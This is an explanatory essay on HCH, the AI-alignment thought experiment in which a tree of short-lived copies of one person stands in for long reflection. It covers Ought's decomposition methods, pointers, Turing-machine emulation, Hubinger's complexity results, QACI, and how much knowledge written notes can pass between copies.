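# Emulating one long-running deliberator with a tree of short-lived human copies

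## Short-lived copies and the aim of long reflection

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Paul Christiano described it in a January 2016 blog post. In it, a person has to answer a question and can consult a machine that replies exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He later objected that the copies of the person might carry out reasoning that none of them understands.

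People usually picture HCH as a tree because consulting the machine amounts to consulting a copy of oneself, who can consult further copies. Every copy is of the same person, the template human. Each one works for a short fixed time, perhaps an hour or a day, writes an answer and stops. Christiano hoped that a tree of these short-lived copies could stand in for the template human thinking for years.

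### How the tree answers a question

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break thinking tasks into pieces, illustrates the basic method in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose the top copy splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and gives three copies one multiplication each. The copy who gets 300 × 5019 still finds it hard, so she asks a further copy for 3 × 5019. That copy, who never learns that the number 351 is involved, works out the answer unaided and replies 15,057. The copy above her adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The top copy adds this to the other two answers, 250,950 and 5,019, and gets 1,761,669.

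The process ends because each question is easier than the one above it. If every copy passed on her question unchanged, the tree would never end and nobody would do any work. A subtler failure is a circular question, whose answer depends on itself. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an undated essay by Christiano on the website Arbital and a precursor of HCH, a person asks whether white wins from a given chess position. She considers each legal move and asks the same question about each resulting position, and whoever receives a checkmate can answer directly. But chess positions can repeat, and a copy who overlooks this may create a loop. "White wins" and "black wins" then fit the definition equally well, so specifying the human does not determine a single HCH for circular questions.

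The definition also relies on two idealizations. One is that every copy starts from the same mental state. In the Arbital essay, the person has the same few days for each question, with only the question and the machine's replies changed. So a copy remembers nothing of what the other copies did, and knows only what the template human knew at the start plus whatever she reads.

The other idealization is that the time a copy spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward her working time. Ought points out that otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top copy's working time, and copies would have little reason to ask other copies questions.

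Both assumptions fail for real people, because nobody can save a person's mind and restart it repeatedly, and a worker keeps thinking after her time runs out. Ought considered workers who had 15 minutes each, and preferred to have a different worker take over after every sub-question. The new worker then lacks anything the previous one had in mind but did not write down. Ought thought this loss was probably acceptable if workers could leave notes.

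HCH comes in two versions that are often confused. In weak HCH, the copies can only ask and answer questions, and they must write out every question and answer in full. This limits the size of what they can handle. For example, a copy with 15 minutes cannot read a list of a million numbers, so nobody can ask her to sort one. Strong HCH adds pointers, which are labels that stand for data. A copy can pass on a pointer, or open part of the data, without reading all of it. She can also send follow-up messages to a copy who has seen the earlier ones.

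Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH a little differently, as copies who talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu notes that this would let them carry out any computation. Zhu also warns that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

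### Why the copies live briefly

Copies are short-lived because of Christiano's plan to approximate the tree with machine learning, not because the definition of HCH limits how long they live. An AI system would learn to imitate a person's answers, many instances of that system would work together on harder questions, and a new system would learn from the results. The first examples have to come from real people. Each example is a complete working session, from reading the question to writing the answer, so a longer life for each copy means more human time per example. Under Christiano's proposal, people could provide many one-day samples but not many one-month ones. Ten thousand samples would take about 27 person-years at a day each and more than 800 at a month each.

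Clever use of the data can reduce the number of sessions, but it doesn't shorten them. In Christiano's Arbital essay, the predictor answers 99% of questions by itself, and the person does a full session for the remaining 1%. Each of those sessions still lasts a few days.

Very long lives raise a different difficulty. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, so no amount of money could buy examples of how a person behaves in their nine-hundredth year, and it isn't obvious what a correct imitation would look like. Zhu adds that limiting how long an early system reflects on a question is one way to keep it too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer wouldn't recognise.

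For the same reason, Zhu tells readers to picture a trained assistant rather than a human in each box of the tree. An imperfect imitation introduces its own errors. The ideal version uses exact copies of a person, which removes those errors and leaves the simpler question of whether many short-lived copies can do the work of one long-running deliberator.

### Why anyone wanted long reflection

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification then available of "a human's enlightened judgment". In *Humans consulting HCH*, the Arbital version of the 2016 post, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" that has few competitors.

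The motive is clearest in the precursor essay. Suppose someone had a function that returned the right answer to any question. They could build a machine that called the function with the question "What should the machine do?" and acted on the answer. Nobody has such a function, and a person's first reaction to a hard question is a poor substitute. The answer they would give after working through every related question they could think of looks like a much better substitute.

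The essay turns this into a definition. Let J be any function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R^J be the function that returns the person's own answers when she has a few days for each question and can consult J as often as she likes. R^J should be at least as good as J, since she can always repeat J's answer. If J = R^J, further consultation and thought change nothing, and Christiano says that J then reflects her considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may randomize its answers. The definition is also practical, because anyone who can compute J can compute R^J by giving the person a few days and access to J.

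Christiano calls the condition J = R^J a reflective equilibrium, a term he borrowed from moral philosophy, where John Rawls proposed it as a method for working out what to believe about right and wrong. A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has no stake in the outcome. She looks for general principles that fit them, and where the two conflict she revises whichever seems less secure, until her principles and judgments agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form, which fits principles to the initial judgments with only minor corrections, from the wide form that Rawls favoured. In the wide form, which Rawls doubted anyone could ever complete, the person weighs all the plausible principles and the arguments for and against them, and may abandon the convictions she started with.

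The two notions differ more than their shared name suggests. Rawls's equilibrium describes how a person's beliefs fit together after she has considered the alternatives. J = R^J requires only that one more round of consultation would not change the answers, and bad answers can meet that requirement. Christiano's example is a "virus", a reply that makes whoever reads it give the same reply to whatever question she is working on. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting anyone. But since stability alone does not make an answer good, the quality has to come from the person and how she uses her time.

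Before proposing HCH, Christiano had already tried to define a goal through a person's long reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the strategy of giving a machine a procedure that would settle the right values, instead of a list of them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) specifies one such procedure exactly. The procedure is to put a simulated person in an imaginary environment with enormous computing resources, let her think for a very long time, and adopt whatever values she finally settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that a machine could pursue without any caveats and not obviously bring about something terrible.

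The 2012 reasoner has one continuous life. She remembers her earlier arguments, or at least remembers having had them, so she doesn't need to explain them to someone new to the inquiry. The danger is that over so much time she could lose her sanity, or come to care about things she would have found repugnant when she began. In HCH, by contrast, each copy starts with the template human's original sanity and values, but she lacks the history of the inquiry and has to learn it by reading within a day.

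### The argument in two premises

The case for using the tree as a stand-in for long reflection can be put as follows:

1. One person who reflected for long enough would reach good answers.
2. The tree can reproduce that reflection.

If both premises hold, the tree reaches good answers too. The premises are independent. Someone might trust a wise person with ten thousand years to think but doubt that one-day copies could do the same job. Someone else might accept that the copies can reproduce any course of thought but doubt that more thinking would improve this particular person's views.

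Zhu supports the first premise by claiming that all difficult insights come from chains of smaller, easier ones. The example is a person who knows only arithmetic and has to prove Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Zhu supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, because people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics. Zhu also supposes that the work takes 100 times as long with each 20-point drop in IQ, so a person with an IQ of 160 would need 200,000 years, a person with an IQ of 140 would need 20 million, and a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2 billion. Zhu concludes that people doubt the premise because they have poor intuitions about what 2 billion years of reflection could achieve.

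The multiplication is correct, but the rungs need more scrutiny. Each rung assumes that the slower person can make every step the faster one makes, given a hundred times as long, and that this ratio stays the same from the first year to the last. The ratio may stay the same for elementary algebra. But if any part of the proof needs an idea that the slower person could never hold in mind, no amount of extra time is enough and the argument fails. The ladder also assumes that the reasoner stays alive, interested and sane throughout, and retains what she has learned.

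Christiano saw the first of these problems. A four-year-old who could consult her own considered judgment would still have worthless opinions about political economy, because she would not think to ask how to approach the question. She would also play terrible chess, whereas an adult with the same help would probably play perfectly. He therefore suspected that there is a threshold above which a reasoner can eventually work out anything and below which extra time hardly helps. He conceded that if there is no threshold, the child's failure is strong evidence that adults will fail too. Even then, he thought, considered judgment would likely be much wiser than people's current judgment.

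Fermat's last theorem is also a favorable example for the premise. A reasoner can check a proof line by line, so 2 billion years of false starts do no harm if one attempt succeeds. The question "What should the machine do?" has no comparable check. A person who reflects on it for a very long time may just move from one view to another, and the ladder gives no reason to think that the last view is the best.

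How much this matters depends on what people want from the tree. It needs far less than the ladder offers if they only want useful assistance. Zhu says that Christiano's programme does not aim to build assistants that can make centuries' worth of philosophical progress, and suggests comparing them to what 1,000 competent people could do in 10 years. But if HCH is meant to define enlightened judgment, the first premise has to hold almost in full.

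Zhu supports the second premise with a single step, in which one copy makes partial progress on a question, shares it with another copy and asks her to make more. She may then do the same in turn. Zhu's larger claims all depend on this first hand-over working. Zhu argues that if the tree can emulate one person thinking for a long time, it can emulate a team of such people, then teams of teams, and eventually the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States.

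A tree of short-lived copies can supply enough total working time. If every copy works for one day and asks ten questions, ten levels hold about 1.1 billion copies, or 3 million years of work. Thirteen levels hold 3 billion years, which is more than the ladder requires. But the years in the ladder are lived by one person who remembers the earlier ones. The copies have no such memory, so the second premise depends on how much of an inquiry one copy can pass to the next. Some defenders make a weaker claim, using the long-lived thinker only as an illustration to make it plausible that many non-experts could together match an expert.

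The weaker reading gives up what the phrase "enlightened judgment" seemed to imply, that the assistant would reach the conclusions its users would have reached. Zhu tells users to expect only that it will reason in ways they approve of. The Arbital version of the HCH post notes a related tradeoff, that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

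Even if both premises hold and the tree returns an answer about what to do, it is unclear whether that answer is the top copy's own judgment or the output of a procedure that she and the other copies carried out. The reasoner of 2012 would have lived through the whole inquiry and could defend the result as something she had come to believe. The top copy has read a few replies, has the rest of one day to consider them, and began that day with the opinions the template human holds now.

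## How copies carry out a long computation by passing it on

The simplest way to get more than one short session of thought out of a person is a chain. Ought writes H for a worker who has 15 minutes, and f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. For three calls the chain is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

and it runs from the inside out. The innermost worker goes first. She receives the task, the number of calls left after hers, which is 2, and the word "init" in place of earlier work. She thinks for 15 minutes and writes down a partial answer. The next worker receives the task, the number 1 and that partial answer, and tries to improve on it. The last one receives a 0, so she knows that nobody will follow her and that she has to write a finished answer.

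A chain of workers can work on a problem for longer than the 15 minutes each one has, as long as that is enough time for each to read the notes she receives and write notes for her successor. But the notes have to contain everything that later workers will need. If a side question takes forty workers to settle, all forty must also copy out the notes on the main question and pass them on, even though they don't need those notes for their own work.

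Recursion removes that burden. A copy who asks a sub-question keeps her place in the argument while she waits, and the copy who answers needs to know only the sub-question. The waiting copies act as storage. If a hundred copies are waiting in a line, each with a page of notes, the tree holds a hundred pages of unfinished work, and no copy has had to read more than one page. Recursion can also reproduce a chain. A copy does her share, asks another copy to continue from her notes, and returns the reply unchanged.

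In HCH, the number of calls is unlimited. For a finite system, Ought attaches a budget to each question. A copy who asks a sub-question decides how much of her own budget it may use. The reply includes the amount used, and the system deducts it from her remaining budget. This forces the process to end, even if some copies break up their questions badly.

Data that is too long to write into a question still needs pointers. In Ought's notation, a copy makes a pointer by putting square brackets around part of her question. If she writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next copy sees "What is #1 * #2?" That copy can open #2 and read 5019, or pass #2 on unopened. If a pointer leads to a book, opening it gives her the first sentence and a pointer to the rest, which she can keep reading or give to someone else.

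A copy can do useful work on data that she never opens. In Ought's procedure for finding the length of a list, she receives #1, a pointer to the list, and asks whether the list is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If not, she asks for the list without its first element and gets back #2. She asks for the length of #2 and gets back #3, asks for 1 + #3 and gets back #4, and replies #4. She never sees the elements or the total. Because the same few actions work for every list, a system that saved her responses could reuse them for lists of any length, which Ought calls caching.

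The data behind a pointer never changes. A copy who wants a different list makes a new one, which gets its own pointer. This stops copies in distant parts of the tree from interfering with one another, and it means each copy only has to give the most helpful reply she can to whoever asked her.

### One step for each copy

Ought points out that pointers, together with either recursion or iteration, make the system computationally universal, so copies can carry out any computation given enough steps and storage. One way to show this is to have them imitate a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* defines this as a machine with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares. The machine starts in some state with the head on some square. At each step it replaces the symbol on that square, moves the head to a neighbouring square and enters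 a new state. A table of instructions determines each step from the current state and symbol.

Alan Turing arrived at this design by asking what a person calculating with pencil and paper can do in a single step (*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, 1936). He called such a person a computer. He assumed that this person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. He thought limiting the states of mind would have little effect on the computation, because the person can write more symbols on the paper instead of keeping a complicated state in his head.

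Turing also gave a version of the argument that avoids states of mind and comes very close to HCH. The person doing the computation can always stop, forget all about it and come back later, provided he leaves a note explaining how to go on. Turing imagined someone who never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note has to enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together completely determine how far the computation has got, so somebody else could pick it up just as well.

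Adding one to a binary number shows how this works in a tree. Four copies are enough to compute 1011 + 1 (11 + 1 in decimal). The machine needs only one working state, "carry", and its head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves one square left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts.

| Copy | Question she receives | What she does | Question she asks | Reply she returns |
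|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 1011 + 1? | Sets up the tape | Tape 1011, head on square 4, carry: what will the tape hold at the end? | 1100 |
| 2 | Tape 1011, head on square 4, carry | Reads 1, writes 0, moves left | Tape 1010, head on square 3, carry | 1100 |
| 3 | Tape 1010, head on square 3, carry | Reads 1, writes 0, moves left | Tape 1000, head on square 2, carry | 1100 |
| 4 | Tape 1000, head on square 2, carry | Reads 0, writes 1, halts | None | 1100 |

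The questions go down the table and the answer comes back up. Copy 4 replies 1100, which is binary for 12, and each copy above her repeats it. Copies 2, 3 and 4 can do their parts without knowing that they are adding anything.

In this version, the questions get longer as the tape does. With pointers, each copy deals only with the squares near the head. Copy 2 would receive "state carry, symbol 1, left #1, right #2", where #1 stands for all the squares to the left of the head, nearest first, and #2 for those to the right. She opens #1 and finds a 1 followed by #3. She then asks the next copy about "state carry, symbol 1, left #3, right [0 followed by #2]". This takes her the same time however long the tape is.

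The copies can use the same table of instructions for every computation, because a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Ought suggests picking a simple universal machine and making each copy responsible for one step. Ought also mentions using the programming language Scheme, whose rules for evaluating expressions resemble the tree of questions. A well-known textbook contains a Scheme interpreter written in Scheme, and Ought thought a restricted version would probably be straightforward to run on the tree.

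But long serial computations need deep trees. A ten-level tree can contain many copies, but its longest line of hand-overs has only ten. If each of those copies carries out one step of a Turing machine, the line completes ten steps. One person's reflection is largely serial, since what she thinks tomorrow depends on what she concluded today. The 2 billion years that Zhu allows the slowest reasoner correspond to a line of about 730 billion one-day copies. A tree can sometimes save depth by having copies try every possible halfway point of a computation at once, but nobody could list the possible halfway points of a person's reflection. HCH allows a line of 730 billion copies, because its definition sets no limit on depth.

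### What chains, trees and pointers can solve

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger works out the hardest problems that HCH and several related proposals could solve. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or storage a machine needs grows with the length of the input. The class P, for polynomial time, contains the problems for which the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Hubinger assumes that the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder.

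In the version of the training scheme that corresponds to HCH, an AI model M learns to predict what the human H would answer with M's help. If it learns this perfectly, then M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q. This is the same condition as Christiano's J = R^J, except that the human has polynomial time instead of a few days. Hubinger counts the scheme as reaching a complexity class if, for every yes-or-no problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which a perfect M always answers correctly, even if the human can't check the answer.

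PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of storage, however long it takes. Hubinger showed that weak HCH can solve the problems in PSPACE by the method of the addition example. Each question contains the machine's whole configuration: its state, the symbol under the head and everything on the tape to either side. The human works out one step. If the machine has halted, she replies "accept" or "reject". Otherwise she asks another copy about the new configuration and repeats the reply. Since the tape is polynomially long, she can read it and copy it out in polynomial time. The proof that she answers correctly starts with the last copy, who sees the machine halt and gives the right answer. The copy before her repeats that answer, so she is correct too, and the same holds for every earlier copy.

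Each copy in this strategy asks at most one question, so a chain is enough. A chain with polynomial-length notes can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because anyone could reproduce its work in polynomial storage by keeping only the latest notes.

EXP contains the problems that a machine can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2 to the power of n, or of n² or n³, for an input of length n. In that time the machine could fill an exponentially long tape, which would be too long to copy into a question. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a workaround in which the copies ask about only one square at one moment, with questions such as "Does square x hold a 1 at time t?" and "Was the head on square x at time t?" The numbers x and t may be enormous, but they are short when written as numerals. The number 2^1000, for example, has only about 300 decimal digits.

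Suppose someone asks a copy what square 2 holds after step 3 of the addition. She asks other copies where the head was after step 2, what state the machine was in and what square 2 held. They reply "square 2", "carry" and "0". She applies the instructions, sees that the machine must have written a 1, and gives that as her answer. The copies who helped her asked similar questions about step 1, and their helpers asked questions about step 0 that anyone can answer from the original problem.

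Hubinger had been working on a similar proof and published it in July 2020 as *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the argument. His version counts tape positions from the head instead of from a fixed end of the tape. The top copy calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have finished, and asks what state the machine is in then. The improvement on PSPACE matters because EXP provably contains problems outside P, so a tree of these idealized humans can solve problems that no single one of them could.

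The tree is much larger, though, because each copy may ask three questions about the previous step. A single question about step 20 could set off more than 5 billion sessions, most of them repeats. If the tape has 20 squares, there are only 462 different questions to ask: the contents of each square, the position of the head and the state of the machine, at each of 21 moments. Identical copies give the same reply to the same question, so caching the replies would reduce the total to 462 sessions.

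The last of these classes is R, the decidable problems. A problem is in R if some machine always halts with the right answer, however much time and storage it needs. Strong HCH reaches all of R. To show this, Hubinger reuses the chain from the PSPACE proof but replaces the written-out tape with pointers to its left and right parts. Each copy then does a fixed amount of work on the tape, and otherwise only copies out the original problem. This works for any machine that eventually halts.

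Pointers don't help with machines that never halt. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a given machine will ever print a 0, and similar reasoning shows that none can determine whether it will ever halt. So the copies have no general way to tell in advance whether a series of hand-overs will end.

### The assumption about the human

Real people cannot run every polynomial-time algorithm, and the readers who commented on Hubinger's post disagreed about how literally to take the assumption that they can. One commenter thought the literal claim was clearly wrong and treated it as an analogy, as in earlier work on AI safety via debate, in which two AI models argue in front of a human judge. A person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that takes only polynomial time, but can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though puzzles of that kind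 are very hard in general. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while people have a fixed amount of time and memory, which a problem in P can easily exceed.

Another commenter, who took the post literally, worried that the existing arguments for the safety of HCH and its relatives would not show that any real system is safe. Those arguments are about the perfect M, and the commenter reasoned that no real AI system will match it because nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't necessarily carry over to real models, but didn't think this had to be bad news, since people could look for guarantees that hold in the imperfect case as well. Hubinger said that in practice the proofs are "something like analogies" that help people see how powerful the different proposals are in theory.

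The comment most relevant to long reflection pointed out that a problem is in P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows the algorithm. The commenter's example was a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem. It runs in constant time because the proof is already written into it. So assuming that a human can run any polynomial-time algorithm means assuming she already has the proof, which Zhu's ladder gives her 2 billion years to find. Hubinger's results concern what the copies could do once they had the right strategy, but finding that strategy may be the hard part.

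This also limits how far universality supports the claim that a tree can reproduce one person's reflection. Copies need a Turing machine's table of instructions to carry out its steps, so to reproduce a deliberator in the same way they would need a program for her mind, which nobody has. Relatedly, the commenter who preferred to read the assumption as an analogy found the proofs less compelling because they depend on simulating Turing machines, which isn't how anyone would expect these systems to work. The original proof for debate instead relied on narrowing down a disagreement, which is also a reason to think that debate would favour honest answers in practice.

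The same hand-over works without a Turing machine. Ought describes using it to continue a conversation with a user. Each copy receives a pointer to the transcript so far and a pointer to the current state, and returns the next message to send and a new state. The contents of a Turing machine's state are known exactly, but a copy handing over an unfinished line of thought has to decide for herself what her successor needs to know.

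### Why storage runs out before steps do

Real copies can also read only a limited amount in a session. Suppose that every question fits into b bits, so there are 2^b possible questions, and that copies have no pointers or shared memory. Since all copies start from the same mental state, what a copy does depends only on the question she receives, as long as nobody makes random choices. If the same question appears twice on a line of questions running down from the top of the tree, the second copy to receive it will do exactly what the first did, so the question will keep recurring and the line will never end. A line that ends can therefore contain at most 2^b questions.

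This limit is very generous in practice. Forty bits, or five typed characters, allow about 1.1 trillion different questions, and Zhu's slowest reasoner would need only 730 billion, one for each day of a 2-billion-year inquiry. But five characters are too few to record what anyone learned on those days.

So the size of the notes becomes a limit long before the number of hand-overs does. A copy who spends four hours of her day reading at 250 words a minute gets through 60,000 words. In a chain without pointers, that is the most she can receive from the people before her, however long they worked. A tree can hold more because the copies waiting for replies keep their own notes, but every question and reply still has to be short enough for a copy to read.

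Counting questions also gives an upper bound on what weak HCH can solve. If the questions stay within some polynomial length, an exponential-time algorithm could compute the reply to every possible question and store the results in a table. Weak HCH with a polynomial-time human therefore can't solve any problem outside EXP. Hubinger had proved only that it can solve every problem in EXP.

Pointers remove the 2^b limit because two copies can see the same words with labels that stand for different data. If the machine adds one to a number that ends in a million 1s, almost every copy receives the question "state carry, symbol 1, left #1, right #2", but the line of copies still ends. Something outside the copies has to store the data, and any real store is finite.

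Long labels can also become a burden. Turing observed that a reader can recognise a theorem by its number when the numbers stay below a thousand or so. If a paper refers to Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to check that number against the theorem's figure by figure. Ought's examples avoid this by restarting the numbering for each copy, so each copy sees only a few short labels.

With pointers, the main constraint is how much a copy must open before she can take a sensible next step. Earlier work on debate established which problems it can solve in principle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure closer to this constraint, the smallest number of bits a human judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. A copy who imitates a Turing machine needs to read very little, only the state and a square or two. It is much harder to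 say how much of a half-finished philosophical argument someone must read before she can usefully continue it.

### QACI, a chain of one person's days

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, also builds a long inquiry out of short stretches of one person's work. It starts from a real event in which a user receives a large file of random data, called the question, thinks for perhaps a day and saves another file, called the answer. The random data serves only to distinguish this event from everything else in the world. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else.

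Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, express this in mathematics. Their definition considers programs that can find the bits of the question file in a complete description of the world and replace them, and it gives more weight to simple, fast programs. The replacement must be exactly as long as the original, so in their example the first replacement is a request to "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros to fill the file. They then treat the user's answer as a mathematical function that scores every action the AI could take.

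This function can also refer to further intervals, because its inputs include everything needed to define them. A user who can't yet say which actions are good can answer with an expression that means "whatever I would have answered if the question file had contained the following notes". In the next interval she finds those notes in the file, continues from them and can do the same again. She is the same person on the same day each time, and only the file is different, much as HCH copies differ only in what they read. Leake's index of the project, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, groups some posts under the heading of QACI as an implementation of long reflection.

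An HCH copy waits for a reply and can think about it, but a QACI user never sees the result of the expression she writes, because her interval ends when she saves the file. If she wants to combine the results of several intervals, her expression has to either specify how or pass them all to another interval. Ought considered, but did not favour, a similar approach in which human workers would write a simple program to combine the replies to their sub-questions.

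The file's fixed length is QACI's version of the b-bit limit. Leake and Persson reserve 2^31 bits of each answer for a signature, a code that ties the answer to its question. The question file is as long as the whole answer file, signature included, so it has room for more than 268 million characters. A user reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about a year to finish that much text. Her reading speed will limit her long before the file's size does, unless the file also contains software to help her search it.

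The expressions can also serve as pointers. Because the definition evaluates them as mathematics, an expression can hold data of any size, pass each interval a small part of it and update the whole with the reply. The same question file can then appear twice without causing a loop.

Only the original day has to take place. Leake and Persson define the AI as a program that looks for an action with a high expected score, so it needs a good estimate of what the chain would eventually return. The user's answers determine how long the chain is.

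## What written notes carry and what they lose

A copy ends her day with an unfinished inquiry, and her successor starts with none of her thinking. Suppose she has spent the day on how much people owe to future generations. She has dropped one argument, half trusts another, and has a worry she hasn't yet been able to put into words. Her thinking could reach her successor as a complete description of her brain, as notes in ordinary language, or as knowledge spread over many copies whom her successor can consult.

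A complete description of her brain would lose nothing, not even the worry she couldn't express. But using one requires a scan that records everything that affects her thinking, and a program that computes how the recorded brain changes over time. It also requires pointers, because no copy could read the whole description. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. At one letter per connection, a copy reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100,000 years to read the description. The tree would instead have to run the program, with each copy carrying out one small step, as in Ought's scheme for a universal Turing machine. A copy doing this would learn nothing about future generations and have nothing to contribute on the subject.

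Notes require only that the writer know what matters and put it into words, and that the reader have time to read it. This is easier in HCH than in ordinary correspondence because the writer and reader began the day in the same mental state. The writer knows which books her successor has read and what each example will remind her of. She can write "same mistake as in my second-year essay" and expect to be understood. So the notes only have to cover what the copies have worked out since their common starting point. A copy who understands them can use all of her own judgment to object to a step, notice a missing case, or decide that the whole line of argument was a mistake. But she won't have a worry the writer never expressed unless something in the notes leads her to it again.

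Many copies together can hold more knowledge than any one of them could read. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano gives the example of a theory that reality is the only object satisfying both A and B, with one person responsible for A and another for B. In a tree, A and B would be stored behind pointers, and whichever copy opened the pointer to A would become the person who knows A.

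A small puzzle shows how this could work. A number between 1 and 77 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 (rule A) and a remainder of 3 when divided by 11 (rule B). A copy who knows neither rule can go through the numbers in order, asking a copy who knows A and a copy who knows B about each, until both say yes at 58. Someone who knew both rules would find it sooner, because she would only have to check A for the six numbers up to 58 that satisfy B. This kind of hand-over works only if the knowledge can be divided into pieces that separate copies can answer questions about. The copy asking the questions can test and combine the answers, but she can't notice anything that is apparent only to someone who sees the pieces together.

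### What a new worker lacks

When copies send each other follow-up messages, as strong HCH allows, Ought treats each stage of the conversation as a separate, permanent object. For example, a copy asks @1 for the size of an American football field and gets back an answer and the label @2, which stands for the same agent just after answering. She can then ask @2, "What about a soccer field?" She can also ask @2 a different question later, and that agent will have no memory of the soccer question.

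Real workers can't resume from a stored state, so a different person has to answer the soccer question, without the thoughts the first worker didn't write down. Ought treats the workspace as if it were the worker's state. The workspace is the page that shows the question, the sub-questions and the replies, and Ought relies on it to give the two workers "roughly comparable mental states".

In this example the page is enough. The new worker can see that the first question was about area and that the first worker looked up the length of the field, so she knows what "what about" means and how to proceed. She would be worse off if the first worker had distrusted the source for the length and hadn't written that down.

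Workers who take over from others lose more information when earlier notes have been erased. In another of Ought's examples, the question is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. One slot on the page holds the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and another holds five possible approaches to the problem. A worker asks others to try each approach and puts the five results in the first slot, overwriting the volume. Someone who had worked on the page from the start would remember the volume and might notice that one of the results was far too large. A worker who takes over later sees only the latest version, so she has to look up the volume again or trust the results.

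Ought suggests that this may not matter. Instead of starting with one person who takes several actions over 15 minutes, designers could start with workers who each have 15 minutes to make a single change to a page. That is reasonable if the goal is to answer questions, but it doesn't support the claim that a tree reproduces one person's reflection, because the tree is supposed to match the continuous worker that Ought is willing to drop.

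Keeping the old versions helps to some extent. Ought describes a command that gives a copy a pointer to the record of the whole computation, which could include the questions above hers. If she doesn't know which unit to give an area in, she can have another copy search the record and work out that square metres would be most useful, instead of asking the copy above her. Ought says this can partly replace communication, as long as the workers' unwritten states of mind don't matter much compared with what they wrote down. That condition holds for areas and bathtubs. It is less likely to hold for a philosophical inquiry, where a copy's main achievement in a day may be a sense that an argument is going wrong. Searching the record also takes time.

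### Reading, writing and thinking time

A copy can think only in the part of her life that she doesn't spend on notes:

thinking time = lifetime − reading time − writing time

Suppose a copy reads 250 words a minute and writes 30. If she lives for 15 minutes and receives 2,000 words, she reads for eight minutes. Writing 150 words for her successor takes another five, which leaves two minutes to think. If she lived for half an hour and handled the same notes, she would have 17 minutes to think, more than eight times as long.

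A copy who runs for eight hours and receives 60,000 words of notes spends four hours reading them. If she then spends 50 minutes adding 1,500 words of her own, she has three hours and ten minutes left to think. If every copy adds the same amount, each one has to read for six minutes longer than the one before. For the 32nd copy after her, reading and writing would take more than the whole eight hours.

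So somebody has to shorten the notes, which is slow because writing a word takes more than eight times as long as reading one. If every copy had to restate the whole inquiry in her own words, an eight-hour copy could receive and pass on at most about 12,900 words, and only if she did no thinking. If she spent half her life thinking, the limit would be about 6,400 words. For a 15-minute copy who did the same, it would be about 200.

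In a tree, one copy could spend eight hours writing a 14,400-word summary that thousands of others could each read in just under an hour. But she would have to decide what to include before anyone knew what those readers would be working on. She could instead write a short overview with pointers to the details, so that readers opened only what they needed. A 500-word overview takes two minutes to read. It saves time only if a reader can tell from it which details matter to her, and a detail that seemed irrelevant to the writer may refute an argument a hundred copies later.

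A reading speed of 250 words a minute is also a high estimate. It suits ordinary prose, but few people come close to it when reading unfamiliar mathematics or a difficult philosophical argument.

### One-week scientists and ten-minute scientists

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued at length about how much a copy must learn before she can contribute. Yudkowsky had asked how copies who know only arithmetic, and can learn some algebra in a day, could produce work that needs calculus, except by running an AI program they don't understand. Zhu had a similar doubt about problems that would take a competent scientist at least a year, such as how to upload a human mind to a computer.

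Christiano asked whether Zhu really thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He argued that people can divide up the work of considering several approaches, even if they lose some efficiency. They can also divide up testing an approach against its constraints, or a hypothesis against many observations. Zhu agreed, and thought it plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could safely replicate any human intellectual progress. But Zhu doubted that 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who carry out steps they don't understand.

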